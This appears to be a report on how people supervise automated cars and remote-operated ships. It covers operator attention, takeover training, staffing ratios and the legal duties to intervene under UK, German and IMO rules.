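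Misplaced trust in automation can be fatal. In May 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a trailer crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. According to an analysis cited by Lynch, Banks and colleagues in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the driver's decisions stemmed partly from a mistaken idea of what the automation could do, and manufacturers share responsibility for giving drivers an accurate one.

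Operators can also trust a system too little. On one hybrid ferry that Man and Persson visited, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. Elsewhere, automation had switched modes during a critical approach without warning, and the crew could only react afterwards. An operator who experiences both excessive and missing alarms learns to ignore the alarms that sound and not to assume that all is well when none do. Repairing the sensors would probably improve that operator's attention more than telling them to be vigilant.

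### Checking that the supervisor is paying attention

The simplest remedy is to monitor the supervisor. Cars with automated lane keeping track the driver's blinks and head movements. Many ships carry an alarm that sounds unless the officer on watch presses a button, or moves near a sensor, every few minutes. Both systems can detect somebody who is asleep or has left. Such checks can also detect a driver who looks away for long periods, as the safety driver did before a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

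Neither check can show that the person understands the scene. Bainbridge raised the same problem with an older method, requiring operators to keep a log, noting that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

A better check would test something the supervisor needs to know. The software might display a question about which of two ships will pass closer, then compare the boat pilot's answer with the radar. Answering would make the pilot look, and a wrong answer would show that they needed to look again. But the question takes attention away from the water, so the software should hold it back while a ship is approaching. Owners would also have to test whether such questions improve real takeovers, since pilots may just become good at answering them.

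### Giving the supervisor real work

Active tasks can keep a supervisor alert and keep skills in use. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A survey pilot could steer the boat through open water to the survey area, then leave the survey lines to the autopilot, which holds them straighter.

Any work given to supervisors to keep them alert has to be useful. Giving them more events to respond to can help, but Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Checking a computer's advice can also add to their workload. She cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

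A task unrelated to the boat may keep the pilot awake but draw their eyes away from it. If the boat needs continuous watching, a suitable task makes the pilot examine the scene they are supervising, such as identifying each new ship or predicting where it will be in ten minutes. Checking sonar data is less suitable.

### Shorter watches and the cost of changing over

If attention fades after half an hour, a centre could change operators every half hour, but each new operator would need time to understand the situation. If that took 15 minutes, as it did for some of the plant operators, the centre would need two people at the desk half of the time.

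Two pilots who sit side by side could avoid much of this problem. One watches closely while the other does lighter work within sight of the same screens, and they swap every half hour. The relief already knows the boats and the traffic. Veitch and colleagues' results suggest that the gain in performance over 30 minutes may be small, so an owner should try the arrangement over full shifts before paying for it.

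Night work is a separate problem. MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships, proposed a chain of centres around the world that would pass ships from one to the next so that all operators worked in daylight. But the centres would have to hand over each ship several times a day, and some handovers could happen in busy waters.

### Takeover drills

Practice has more evidence behind it than most remedies. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had already been through one takeover responded sooner to later ones, and the untrained participants in Pazouki's study did badly. How long the benefit lasts is less certain. If a boat needs manual help once every three months, its pilot gets four real takeovers a year, so even one drill a month would quadruple the pilot's practice.

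According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach trainees how a process generally behaves, but they can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. Still pictures are enough to teach them to recognize some faults, but if the sign of a fault is a gradual change, as with the weakening thruster, they need a simulation that shows the change over time.

No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies and having them solve unfamiliar problems using what they already know. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. A boat pilot's drills should therefore include cases that the manual does not cover, such as a radar that works but shows every ship half a mile from its true position.

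Her last irony is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because a system that rarely needs help gives its operators almost no practice. If an owner buys a more reliable boat and cuts the training budget, the pilots may be poorly prepared when they finally have to intervene.

### What IMO asks of operators and watches

Under IMO's code for autonomous ships, remote operators should be qualified to at least the level required by the STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. They should also have extra training in remote operation, show that they can do the work, and become familiar with each ship before they take responsibility for it. Where a ship has both a crew and a remote centre, the crew and remote operators should practise handling emergencies and system failures together.

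IMO says that staffing levels should allow for fatigue and provide enough hours of rest. The STCW Convention generally requires at least ten hours of rest in any 24, which can leave up to 14 hours for work. That limit protects against exhaustion but does little to prevent boredom, which can set in early in a watch. IMO addresses boredom in a single line, calling for duties that "maintain operational attentiveness", and leaves owners and authorities to decide what those duties are. It also expects a company's safety management to consider the particular stresses of the work.

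IMO lets authorities accept remote experience in place of time at sea when an operator renews a certificate. The rule is practical, because few people would take a shore job if it meant losing their qualification, but it could make skill loss worse. An operator could stay certified for years without feeling how a ship responds to a swell. Authorities could reduce the risk by asking for evidence of recent manual takeovers as well as hours at the desk.

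Man and Persson's participants still saw the lack of training standards and certificates for remote centres as a major barrier. IMO's code describes in general terms what operators should be able to do, but it contains no syllabus.

### The fan-out formula

Owners want one person to supervise several machines, and robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number "fan-out". It depends on how long a machine can work usefully without attention, which they call neglect time, and how much time each interaction takes:

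fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a vessel can run for 20 minutes before it needs attention, and the operator then spends 4 minutes on it. The formula gives 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 vessels. While the first vessel runs alone for 20 minutes, the operator can spend 4 minutes on each of the other five before returning to the first.

The calculated figure of six vessels per operator is an upper limit, not a safe staffing level. Each vessel needs 4 minutes of attention in every 24, so six vessels take up all of the operator's time and leave none for dealing with an emergency, taking a break or rechecking something odd. If one interaction takes 10 minutes instead of 4, the next vessel waits an extra 6 minutes, and so does every vessel after it until the operator finds a way to catch up.

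Olsen and Goodrich point out that interactions take longer as the number of machines grows, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. If this lengthens each interaction from four minutes to five, the formula gives five vessels instead of six. Operators who distrust a machine also step in before it needs them, which shortens the neglect time.

Neglect time also measures usefulness rather than safety. Olsen and Goodrich define it as the time before a robot's performance falls below an acceptable level. A boat can be making perfect progress along its survey line even though it will have to avoid an approaching ship in 90 seconds. To plan for safety, the owner needs T_DL, which can change from one minute to the next.

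The formula also leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting while the operator works out what is happening, deals with another vehicle, or fails to notice that one needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added these waits, using a simulation of uncrewed aircraft. Including them cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, and the main cause was the operator's loss of situational awareness. Even when the aircraft were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, the number fell by 36 per cent.

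If the same cuts applied to the six vessels, one operator could handle two in the worse case and fewer than four in the better one. These numbers are only a rough guide, because boats are slower than aircraft and usually leave the operator more time, but they show how far the formula can overestimate the number of vehicles one operator can handle when vehicles have to wait.

### When a second vessel asks for help

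Now suppose that routine checks take no time at all, and that each of six vessels needs a 10-minute intervention every two hours on average. The requests come at random and do not depend on one another. While the operator is busy with one vessel, the average number of requests from the other five is:

5 × 10 ÷ 120 = 0.42

If requests arrive randomly and independently, the chance that none arrives is e^−0.42, or 0.66, so the chance of at least one is about 34 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of vessels.

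| Vessels | Share of time spent on interventions | Chance of another request during one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 25% | 15% | 1% |
| 4 | 33% | 22% | 3% |
| 6 | 50% | 34% | 7% |
| 8 | 67% | 44% | 12% |

An operator supervising six vessels may not have room for more, even though interventions take up only half the time. In an eight-hour watch, the vessels would make about 24 requests, and during about eight of the resulting interventions another vessel would ask for help.

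Whether this is dangerous depends on what a vessel can do while it waits. A request that arrives halfway through a 10-minute intervention waits five minutes. When the example survey boat detected a ship 3 miles away, it had just under 5.8 minutes before it had to begin its turn, so a five-minute wait would leave the operator less than a minute to understand the scene. The delay does little harm if the boat can turn away safely by itself, or if it is drifting 50 miles from land with no ships nearby.

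Shortening each intervention from 10 minutes to 5 would reduce the chance of a second request arriving during it from 34 per cent to 19. The supervisor would also reach any second request sooner.

### Shared weather and shared failures

The 34 per cent figure depends on the requests being independent, and they often are not. Six boats surveying the same block meet the same fog. If the fog makes each boat ask for help every 40 minutes instead of every two hours, the chance of a second request during an intervention rises to 71 per cent. Together the boats then need 90 minutes of help every hour, so a single operator falls further behind for as long as the fog lasts. An average taken over a calm month would not show this problem.

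A shared link can fail for all the boats at once. If the centre's connection drops and then returns, and the operator needs two minutes to check each boat and take back responsibility, the sixth boat waits ten minutes. A faulty software update could also affect the whole fleet, and the same bug may make every boat's alert misleading.

More operators in the same room would help with the fog, but not while the link was down. The boats would then depend on their fallback states, which have to work together. If all six boats head for the same waiting area, they may get in one another's way. IMO asks that a centre's failure and recovery not put its ships in an unsafe state. A centre can test this only by cutting off several ships together, since a test with one ship would not show whether ships obstruct one another.

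Owners can also reduce the overlap by giving each operator boats in different places, so that fog in one area affects only some of them. The operator then has to keep different coasts, tides and traffic in mind. Man and Persson's participants worried that an operator might apply what they know about one vessel to another, which researchers call the carryover effect. An operator who has just switched from a boat in deep water might forget that the next one has a shoal to its right.

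### Who watches the other vessels

When a supervisor is handling an emergency on one vessel, someone else has to supervise the others. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operation for automated road vehicles, takes up Hashimoto and colleagues' question of how many extra operators a centre needs when one of its vehicles requires a takeover. They consider up to one for each remaining vehicle, or five for a fleet of six.

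At one remote centre that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator temporarily watches the whole fleet while a colleague deals with a critical event. In the six-vessel example, a backup who could take the second request would reduce the chance that a vessel had to wait from 34 per cent to about 7 per cent. Participants thought the arrangement could be fragile with a larger fleet. When taking over, the backup also has to understand what several vessels are doing while the colleague is too busy to explain. A backup who has followed the same screens all along is much more useful than one who comes in from another room.

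Extra people help only if each knows what to do. In June 2018, a British military drone called Watchkeeper had an accident while trying to land at an airfield in Wales. Five people were in the control station, including two pilots, a spare pilot and an instructor. Lynch and colleagues drew lessons from the accident for remote ship centres, stressing clearly defined roles as well as training, good displays and situational awareness. For a centre with a backup, this means deciding in advance who takes which vessel and having that person say aloud that they have it.

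### Ratios in use and ratios on paper

The ratios that companies use vary with how safely each machine can wait for help.

| Arrangement | People on duty | Machines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOCEAN survey boats, piloting | One pilot | One boat | In use (2021 slides) |
| XOCEAN survey boats, data quality | One surveyor | Three boats | In use (2021 slides) |
| Electric and hybrid ferries | Two navigators and one engineer | Four to six ferries | Envisaged by one operator |
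| MUNIN's uncrewed ships | One operator | Six ships | Proposed |
| GUSS orchard sprayers | One person in a pickup | Up to eight sprayers | In use |

A sprayer in an empty orchard can stop and wait for its supervisor. A surveyor can usually deal with poor sonar data later, because the boat can survey the strip again. One surveyor can therefore look after three boats. An approaching ship needs a prompt response, and XOCEAN gave each boat its own pilot.

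MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator has been influential, but it has little evidence behind it. The operator would actively watch each ship for 5 minutes and then passively watch all six for 30. Arholm notes that the project did not explain how it had tested the number and that it marked the results as inconclusive. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a six-ship scheme for quiet open water that allows about 10 minutes per ship each hour, so six ships would fill the whole hour. The same review concludes that it is hard to monitor even one uncrewed vessel effectively with current displays.

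Arholm tested the question on a small scale at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Thirteen men with some navigation experience watched one, three or six simulated vessels through four scenarios, three of which included a deliberate incident. Those with three or six vessels felt less aware of the situation and reported a higher workload than those with one. Each group had only about four people and the display was a first version, so the result is more a warning about that system than a general limit on how many vessels one person can supervise, although it agrees with Veitch and colleagues' result.

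Staffing costs, however, give owners a reason to assign more boats to each pilot. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. Four boats with one pilot on duty for each would need about 17 pilots, and assigning two boats to each pilot would halve that number. One remote centre operator told Man and Persson that its business depended largely on reducing crew costs, which it put at 50 to 60 per cent of operating costs on short routes. Rules that require a crew on board remove much of that saving, so they give owners more reason to have each pilot ashore supervise more boats.

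### Several ships under the IMO code

IMO does not set a maximum number of ships per operator. A centre that runs several ships should have a separate document for each one, stating the minimum staff needed to operate that ship safely. It also needs a master plan that covers watchkeeping and other tasks for all the ships, and every flag state that issued one of the documents has to approve the plan.

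The plan matters because all six documents could name the same operator and each still look adequate by itself. Only the shared plan would show that the six ships had one person between them. IMO also notes that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require reviewing the original assumptions.

Other provisions cover cases where several ships need attention at once. A desk that shows alerts for more than one ship should sort them by ship and be able to pass one ship's alerts to another desk. An abnormal situation that affects several ships should count as an alarm. When a ship has an emergency, dedicated operators, including its master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

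IMO allows only one master to be responsible for a ship at a time, but does not expressly prevent one master from being responsible for several uncrewed ships. A master dealing with a fire on one ship cannot give proper attention to the others, so somebody else has to take command of them. IMO asks that a new master have enough time to understand the situation before accepting responsibility. The owner therefore needs a second qualified master on duty who already knows the ships.

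## When the duty to intervene arises and who bears it

Road and maritime law differ on whether a person supervising an autonomous vehicle or vessel must intervene before an alarm sounds. A remote pilot who is awake, trained and supervising only one boat may still do nothing while it heads for a yacht, because no alarm has sounded and the pilot believes the software is responsible for steering until one does.

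### Watching, responding and acting unasked

A supervisor can owe three duties. A duty to watch means following the scene the whole time. A duty to respond means taking over when the system issues a takeover request. A duty to act unasked means stepping in without a request once a danger or failure is evident.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h when a tyre starts to lose air. A driver with a duty to watch should notice the car pulling to one side almost at once. That driver cannot read or watch a film, because the car covers 72 m during a two-second glance away. A driver who only has to respond to takeover requests may read until the car issues one, and breaks no duty by reading on if the car never detects the fault. A driver who must also act without a request may read too, but has to take over once the car lurches hard enough for anyone in the seat to feel it.

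The duty to act without being asked is the hardest to define, because what is evident depends on what the person was doing. Smoke from the dashboard is evident to someone who is reading, but a lorry drifting across the lane ahead is evident only to someone who is looking at the road. A law that required the driver to react to the lorry would in effect restore the duty to watch the road.

### Drivers who must keep watching

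A driver using Level 2 assistance has to keep watching the road and so owes all three duties. The driver must correct the system as soon as it makes a mistake, even without a warning, because United Nations rules for driver control assistance systems leave the driver responsible for driving. The rules also require the car to check that the driver is still engaged.

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* clearly distinguishes such a car from a self-driving one. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on how to put the Act into practice, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in driving". A car that is safe only while somebody watches fails this test, and the person behind the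 wheel is an ordinary driver. Rødseth and Wennersberg distinguish automatic from autonomous ships in much the same way.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Some self-driving features need a responsible person, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge while the feature is engaged. The user-in-charge must be in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but not controlling it.

Under section 47, the user-in-charge (the person in the driving seat) commits no offence that arises from the way the vehicle drives, such as breaking the speed limit or going through a red light.

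The protection can continue after the person has taken over. Suppose the car hands back control when it is already too close to a lorry, and the driver hits the lorry a second later. The driver is not guilty if the collision results from what the car did earlier, unless it also results from driving that fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This part of the Act may matter a good deal in practice, because in the Level 2 takeovers that Wang and Zhou studied, the danger often peaked about a second after the driver took control.

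Section 48 removes the protection once the car has issued a valid transition demand and the transition period has ended. The Act doesn't fix the length of that period. If it were ten seconds, and the user-in-charge went on reading throughout, the position would be:

- Six seconds after the demand, the car breaks the speed limit. The user-in-charge is still protected.
- Twelve seconds after the demand, the car is making a safe stop, as its authorisation requires, and commits an offence by obstructing the road. The user-in-charge can be guilty.
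- Twelve seconds after the demand, the car swerves dangerously instead of stopping safely. The user-in-charge is protected again, because the car has to deal safely with a person who fails to take over.

A demand is valid only if it meets the requirements of the vehicle's authorisation. As far as reasonably practicable, anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge must be able to perceive it, and the government must pay particular attention to people with disabilities. A car that relied on a chime alone could fail this requirement if the driver were deaf. The period after the demand must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and the car must give another signal when it ends.

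The Act makes the user-in-charge answerable for the driving if they have not taken over in time. This has much the same effect as an express duty to take over, which the Act does not impose on anyone.

### Where the protection stops

Three other exceptions cover matters that the user-in-charge can control without driving. The protection does not apply to a parking offence if the person chose to leave the vehicle where it had stopped. It does not cover unpaid tolls or road charges. Nor does it apply if the person deliberately interfered with the vehicle's equipment so that the feature would work outside its authorised places or conditions, or knew that somebody else had.

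For every other purpose, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The Department for Transport says this means the person needs a suitable licence, must not be over the limit for alcohol or drugs, and must stay awake in the driving seat. Someone who climbs into the back keeps the driver's duties until another person takes charge or the feature switches off. Going by the wording, that person also loses the main protection, because a user-in-charge must be in a position to take control.

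In court, the user-in-charge must prove that the protection applies. A driver accused of speeding, for example, must show that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the period for responding to a valid takeover demand had not ended. If they argue instead that the car handled a missed takeover unsafely, they only have to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The outcome would often depend on the car's record of when it issued each demand.

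These rules can discourage people from intervening. A user-in-charge who sees a hazard and does nothing commits no driving offence, but one who takes the wheel becomes the driver and could commit an offence by steering badly. Parliament reduced this problem by protecting drivers who drive competently after taking over from a car that has made a mistake, but a cautious person might still conclude that it is safer to wait for the car to alert them. One argument for the British approach is that a person who looks up from a film may have a poor grasp of the traffic, and a hasty swerve could be worse than letting the car brake.

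### What Britain has still to decide

The August 2024 text of the Act marks sections 46 to 52 as not in force. Nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government has authorised a vehicle. The Department for Transport was still working out how authorisation should work when it ran a call for evidence from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026.

The department starts from the position that a user-in-charge need not look at the road. They may use the car's built-in screen, because it switches off when a transition demand begins, but not a mobile phone. The department's earlier simulator study supports this distinction, since few phone users at one of its two sites put the phone away before driving. But the slowest person in the study was reading a magazine, which the car cannot interrupt either.

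The call for evidence leaves several choices open. The government could lift some bans on what drivers may do, using its power to amend older traffic laws. It could require special training for users-in-charge, with repeat tests. It could set a minimum transition period, such as the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157, or leave manufacturers to justify their own, as in the newer UN rules. It could also let the transition demand vary with the situation or the person, or require all manufacturers to use a standard design.

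These choices affect one another. Allowing more absorbing activities makes people slower to take over, so the government would have to lengthen the minimum period or accept that more people would lose their protection before they are ready to drive. A standard design would help anyone who hires an unfamiliar car. A period tailored to each person would be fairer to slow drivers but harder for them to prove in court, because they would have to know what period the car had given them.

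Some self-driving features will not need a user-in-charge. A licensed operator, which may be a company, will oversee the journey, and the operator rather than the person in the car will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems.

### Germany's obvious circumstances

Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (StVG, 1909) in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's current text, gives drivers a similar freedom but requires more of them. Under section 1b, drivers using an automated function may turn away from the traffic and from controlling the vehicle. They must stay receptive enough to take over at any time, and must do so when the system prompts them to or when they recognise, or must recognise because of "obvious circumstances", that the conditions for using the function properly no longer exist.

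If a tyre is leaking, a driver in Germany has to take over when the car lurches, even if the car has not issued a request. In Britain, sections 46 to 49 contain no such duty. The German rule makes the most difference when the car has a fault it cannot detect but the person can feel, hear or smell.

A driver who would have driven differently does not always have a duty to intervene. Some of the Dutch driving assessors in Bazilinskyy and colleagues' experiment took over because they thought the car was holding up traffic. Such impatience would not trigger the German duty, because a slow car may still be operating within its proper conditions.

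The driver has to take over *unverzüglich*, which in German civil law means without culpable delay. A driver may therefore take the time needed to put down a book and look at the road, but may not continue reading. The Act also requires the system to alert the driver with a sufficient reserve of time, but does not specify a number of seconds.

Different rules apply to driverless vehicles operating within an approved area. Under the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, a person called the technical supervisor can switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres remotely. The vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring by this person. If it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends data for the supervisor to judge.

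The supervisor has to assess the proposal and approve it if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre is safe. The supervisor also has to switch the function off promptly when the vehicle signals the need, assess the vehicle's reports about its condition, and contact the passengers at once if it goes into its safe stop. The vehicle triggers each of these duties. It must also reject any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, so safety does not depend entirely on either of them.

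| Person | Must watch all the time? | Must respond to a request? | Must act unasked? | What they may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with Level 2 assistance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing that takes their attention off the road |
| British user-in-charge | No | In effect, before the transition period ends | Not under sections 46 to 49 | Use the built-in screen, but not a phone, and not sleep |
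| German driver using an automated function | No | Yes, without culpable delay | Yes, in obvious circumstances | Turn away from the traffic while staying receptive |
| German technical supervisor | No | Yes | Not among the listed duties | Other work that leaves them able to respond |

### The ship's master and the remote operator

At sea, the main duty belongs to the human master, whom IMO's code always holds responsible for the ship. The master should have the means to intervene, and may be on board or in a remote operations centre. But if anyone is on board, the master should be there too, to keep them safe.

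This last rule makes sense for crew and technicians, but it can hardly apply to survivors rescued from the water. IMO also expects uncrewed ships to be able to shelter survivors, and asks that they be able to talk to the remote centre. Once survivors are on board, the ship has people on it while its master is ashore, which conflicts with a literal reading of the rule.

The crew and remote operators who manage the ship also have duties. They should be able to understand what the system tells them, supervise it, check its decisions "as appropriate" and override it if necessary. They should always be able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". They should get ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they assume responsibility.

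These provisions call for more than responding to alarms. A person who supervises a system and checks its decisions will sometimes find a mistake before any alert sounds, and the power to override "if required" does not depend on a request. The IMO provisions are therefore closer to the German driver's duty than to the British one, but they include no test, such as obvious circumstances, for when a failure to act becomes a breach.

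A remote watch must also satisfy the older STCW Convention, which requires the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be physically on the bridge or in a place directly associated with it, such as the chartroom. IMO's new code lets a ship's flag authority treat a remote operations centre as such a place, even if it is in another country. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of these centres to decide the point. The objection is reasonable, because an officer in the chartroom can feel the ship move and reach the bridge in seconds, while a remote operator can do neither.

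The committee also decided that it did not yet need separate provisions on how a master may delegate tasks. On a conventional ship, the master can rely for much of this on long-established practice, reflected in standing orders and the officers' training. A remote master has less established practice to follow when delegating collision avoidance to software, the radio to a colleague and the engine to a technician.

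### Who the code covers

The code is not mandatory, so it binds a ship's owner only if a government makes it a condition of approval or writes it into national law. Even then, it applies only where the flag authority considers compliance with existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

The code mainly covers cargo ships that fall under the first chapter of SOLAS, the principal treaty on ship safety. SOLAS counts almost any ship that does not carry passengers as a cargo ship, so a survey boat can count as one. But that chapter generally covers cargo ships only if they make international voyages and measure at least 500 gross tonnage, a figure based on a ship's enclosed volume. A survey boat 4.5 m long is excluded because it measures a few tons at most. The code also leaves out warships and vessels that a government uses only for non-commercial service, which would include many state-run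 survey craft.

Each government decides whether to accept IMO's invitation to apply the code to smaller vessels. For a small British boat, the Society of Maritime Industries' voluntary code is more directly relevant. An owner may still want to follow IMO's provisions on the master and the remote operators, which depend more on people and procedures than on space on board. The provisions on sheltering survivors are harder to follow on a small boat because they require space.

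IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a timetable for governments to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, with entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations told the IMO committee that this was unrealistic and suggested 2036. In the meantime, governments are supposed to collect experience with the voluntary code systematically. The committee ran out of time to draw up a framework for this in May 2026 and deferred it to its next session. The invitation circular, IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), schedules that session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so it had produced no result by 5 December.

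### Keeping a look-out

The international collision regulations of 1972 apply much more widely than IMO's new code, covering vessels of every size on the high seas and in connected waters that seagoing vessels can use. They therefore still apply to a small survey boat outside the code, although national laws may differ on whether an uncrewed craft is a vessel.

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means that suit the conditions, so that the situation and the risk of collision can be fully appraised. The duty applies even when no alarm has sounded and no other vessel is nearby.

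This creates a difficulty for the boat that UST Media described, which opens its cameras to the operator only after its software has found something. If "sight and hearing" must be human, nobody is keeping a look-out between alerts, however good the software is. The boat may comply by itself if cameras, microphones and software count as sight and hearing, provided that they achieve a full appraisal. Rule 5 places the duty on the vessel and does not specify whether the sight and hearing must be human, presumably because the question did not arise in 1972. IMO requires autonomous ships to comply with the collision regulations, but its chapter on navigation does not settle this point.

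An owner who wants to comply with Rule 5 under either reading needs a person watching live video and listening to live sound, as well as the sensors. XOCEAN's round-the-clock pilots with cameras come close to this. A boat could meet Rødseth and colleagues' requirement that the time available for help to come exceed the time needed, and still break Rule 5 on the stricter reading if no person is keeping a look-out.

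Under Rule 2, following the other rules does not excuse an owner, master or crew who neglect a precaution that ordinary seamanship or the special circumstances require. It also allows a vessel to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A master may therefore be at fault even if the vessel's software follows every steering rule correctly. For example, the steering rules might allow a vessel to hold its course past a group of dinghies, but an experienced sailor would slow down in case one capsized.

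Under the rules for crossing vessels, another vessel's failure to give way can create a duty to act within minutes, without any request. Suppose a motor yacht approaches the example survey boat from its left and a collision is likely. The yacht must give way, and the survey boat must at first hold its course and speed. Once it becomes apparent that the yacht is not giving way, the survey boat may turn. When the two are so close that the yacht can no longer prevent a collision alone, the survey boat must act.

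Software can make that turn, and must when time is short. If it doesn't, legal responsibility depends on whether a person neglected something. Rule 2 names the owner, the master and the crew. A remote operator ashore is not clearly any of these, unless national law or the ship's documents make them part of the crew.

IMO adds that an autonomous ship "does not have any privilege over conventional ships". Other vessels do not have to keep clear of it merely because it has nobody on board.

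### Helping people in distress

A master may have to abandon a survey even when the boat is within its operational envelope and every system is working. Under Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, states must require the masters of their ships to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea. Masters must also go to people in distress as fast as possible once they hear of it, if this can reasonably be expected of them and would not seriously endanger their ship or the people on it.

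Information that someone is in distress may come from a radio call, a flare or a coastguard officer on the telephone. The boat may not issue a takeover request, because its software monitors the boat's own safety, which a distant flare does not threaten. The remote centre therefore has to listen for distress calls around each boat, and the operator has to recognise that a person waving from a dinghy may need help and is not just an obstacle to steer round.

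The master's options then depend on the vessel. IMO asks for a plan specific to each ship, rescue equipment that people can use safely without help from a crew, and somewhere for survivors to stay until they reach safety. On a large cargo ship, the equipment might be a ladder or a rescue platform that survivors can climb onto by themselves. Survivors also need to know how to talk to the remote centre.

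The example survey boat could offer much less. At 4 knots it would take 75 minutes to reach someone 5 nautical miles away, and it has no crew to lift anyone out of the water. Its master should at least pass on the distress call and send the boat if it could be useful. Once there, it could stay close, show a light, send pictures to the coastguard and give rescuers an exact position. A float or a rope along its side would give a swimmer something to hold. These cost little, but the owner has to fit them before the boat sails.

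SOLAS excuses a master from going to help people in distress if the master is unable to, or if going would be unreasonable or unnecessary, but the master must record the reason. A remote master should have a better reason than the owner's failure to consider that the vessel might need to help.

### Always ready, and free to do something else

Ships' masters have long been responsible for their ships even while asleep, relying on the officer on the bridge to call them early enough. With conditional autonomy, software takes over some or all of the officer's role, and the master's freedom to sleep depends on whether the software detects trouble and calls for help as well as an officer would.

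Someone obliged only to respond is ready, in this sense, if they can act before a deadline, so they are free to do anything they can drop in time. A driver with ten seconds can watch a film on a screen that switches itself off, but cannot sleep. With a reliable 20-minute warning, a ship's crew can sleep but cannot go ashore. The deadline has to be long enough for slow people as well as average ones, or the law will permit an activity and then punish some people who do it for responding too late.

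The two obligations conflict when the person must also notice what the machine has missed. Under Germany's section 1b, drivers may turn away but must react to obvious circumstances. These rules are compatible if the circumstances need only be obvious to somebody who has turned away, such as a lurch, a loud bang or the smell of burning. If a court asked what an attentive driver would have seen through the windscreen, it would punish people for using a freedom that the same section gives them. The narrower reading is better, although it leaves nobody with a duty to react to a silent hazard that the car has failed to detect and the driver has not seen.

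IMO's wording is harder to reconcile. IMO says that the crew and remote operators responsible should "always" be able and prepared to take over, but it also asks for enough hours of rest. "Always" must therefore mean that enough of them are ready at any time, while the others are off duty. Giving those on duty ample time to understand the situation suggests that they need not already be following it. But the collision regulations require a continuous look-out, so at least one person on duty has to be watching unless the software's look-out counts. An operator with six boats cannot keep a continuous look-out for all of them.

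Owners should tell each supervisor which duty applies to each boat, because "be ready to intervene" could mean either watching the screen or staying within reach of the alarm. A supervisor who assumes the second when the owner meant the first may not be watching when a yacht appears.

### Responsible without the means to act

The law can name someone as responsible without ensuring that they can do the job. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz, a legal scholar at Dalhousie University in Canada, calls this a "capability gap". It exists when a ship's master lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention that the role requires. This differs from the more familiar responsibility gap, in which nobody answers for what an autonomous machine does. The IMO's code avoids a responsibility gap by always requiring a master.

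The master first needs enough information to judge what the software proposes. A master who sees only a green light and the words "course change proposed" can confirm the change but cannot judge it. Leite Neves da Luz thinks the master must be able to tell whether the software's output is reliable in the present conditions, but need not reconstruct every step of its calculation. For instance, the display could show that only the radar has detected the ship the course change is meant to avoid.

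An operator with good information may still have too little time to intervene. In the earlier example of a speedboat 300 m away, the operator had about eight seconds, too few to understand the scene and steer. The master is still responsible for the safe operation of the boat during that time. Since no person could have overridden the turn, this can be fair only if the responsibility is for earlier decisions, such as taking the boat into water full of speedboats or sailing with an avoidance system that had failed its last test.

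Authority depends on the organisation, because the owner normally decides how many boats each operator watches, how good the satellite link is and when the software changes. A master who finds five boats too many to watch needs the power to call one in. IMO wants each company's safety management system to preserve the master's "overriding authority". A master could rely on this to refuse, but it would be of little use to one who expected to lose their job for doing so.

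Without records, nobody can tell afterwards whether the master had a real chance to intervene. IMO asks ships to keep detailed logs for at least 30 days.

IMO comes close to addressing the gap by saying that owners should not give remote operators any task that they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the centre. Applied strictly, this would prevent an owner from making an operator responsible for avoiding the speedboat by hand. But the provision covers only tasks given to remote operators. The master remains responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, and so can be left responsible for tasks that nobody else can do.

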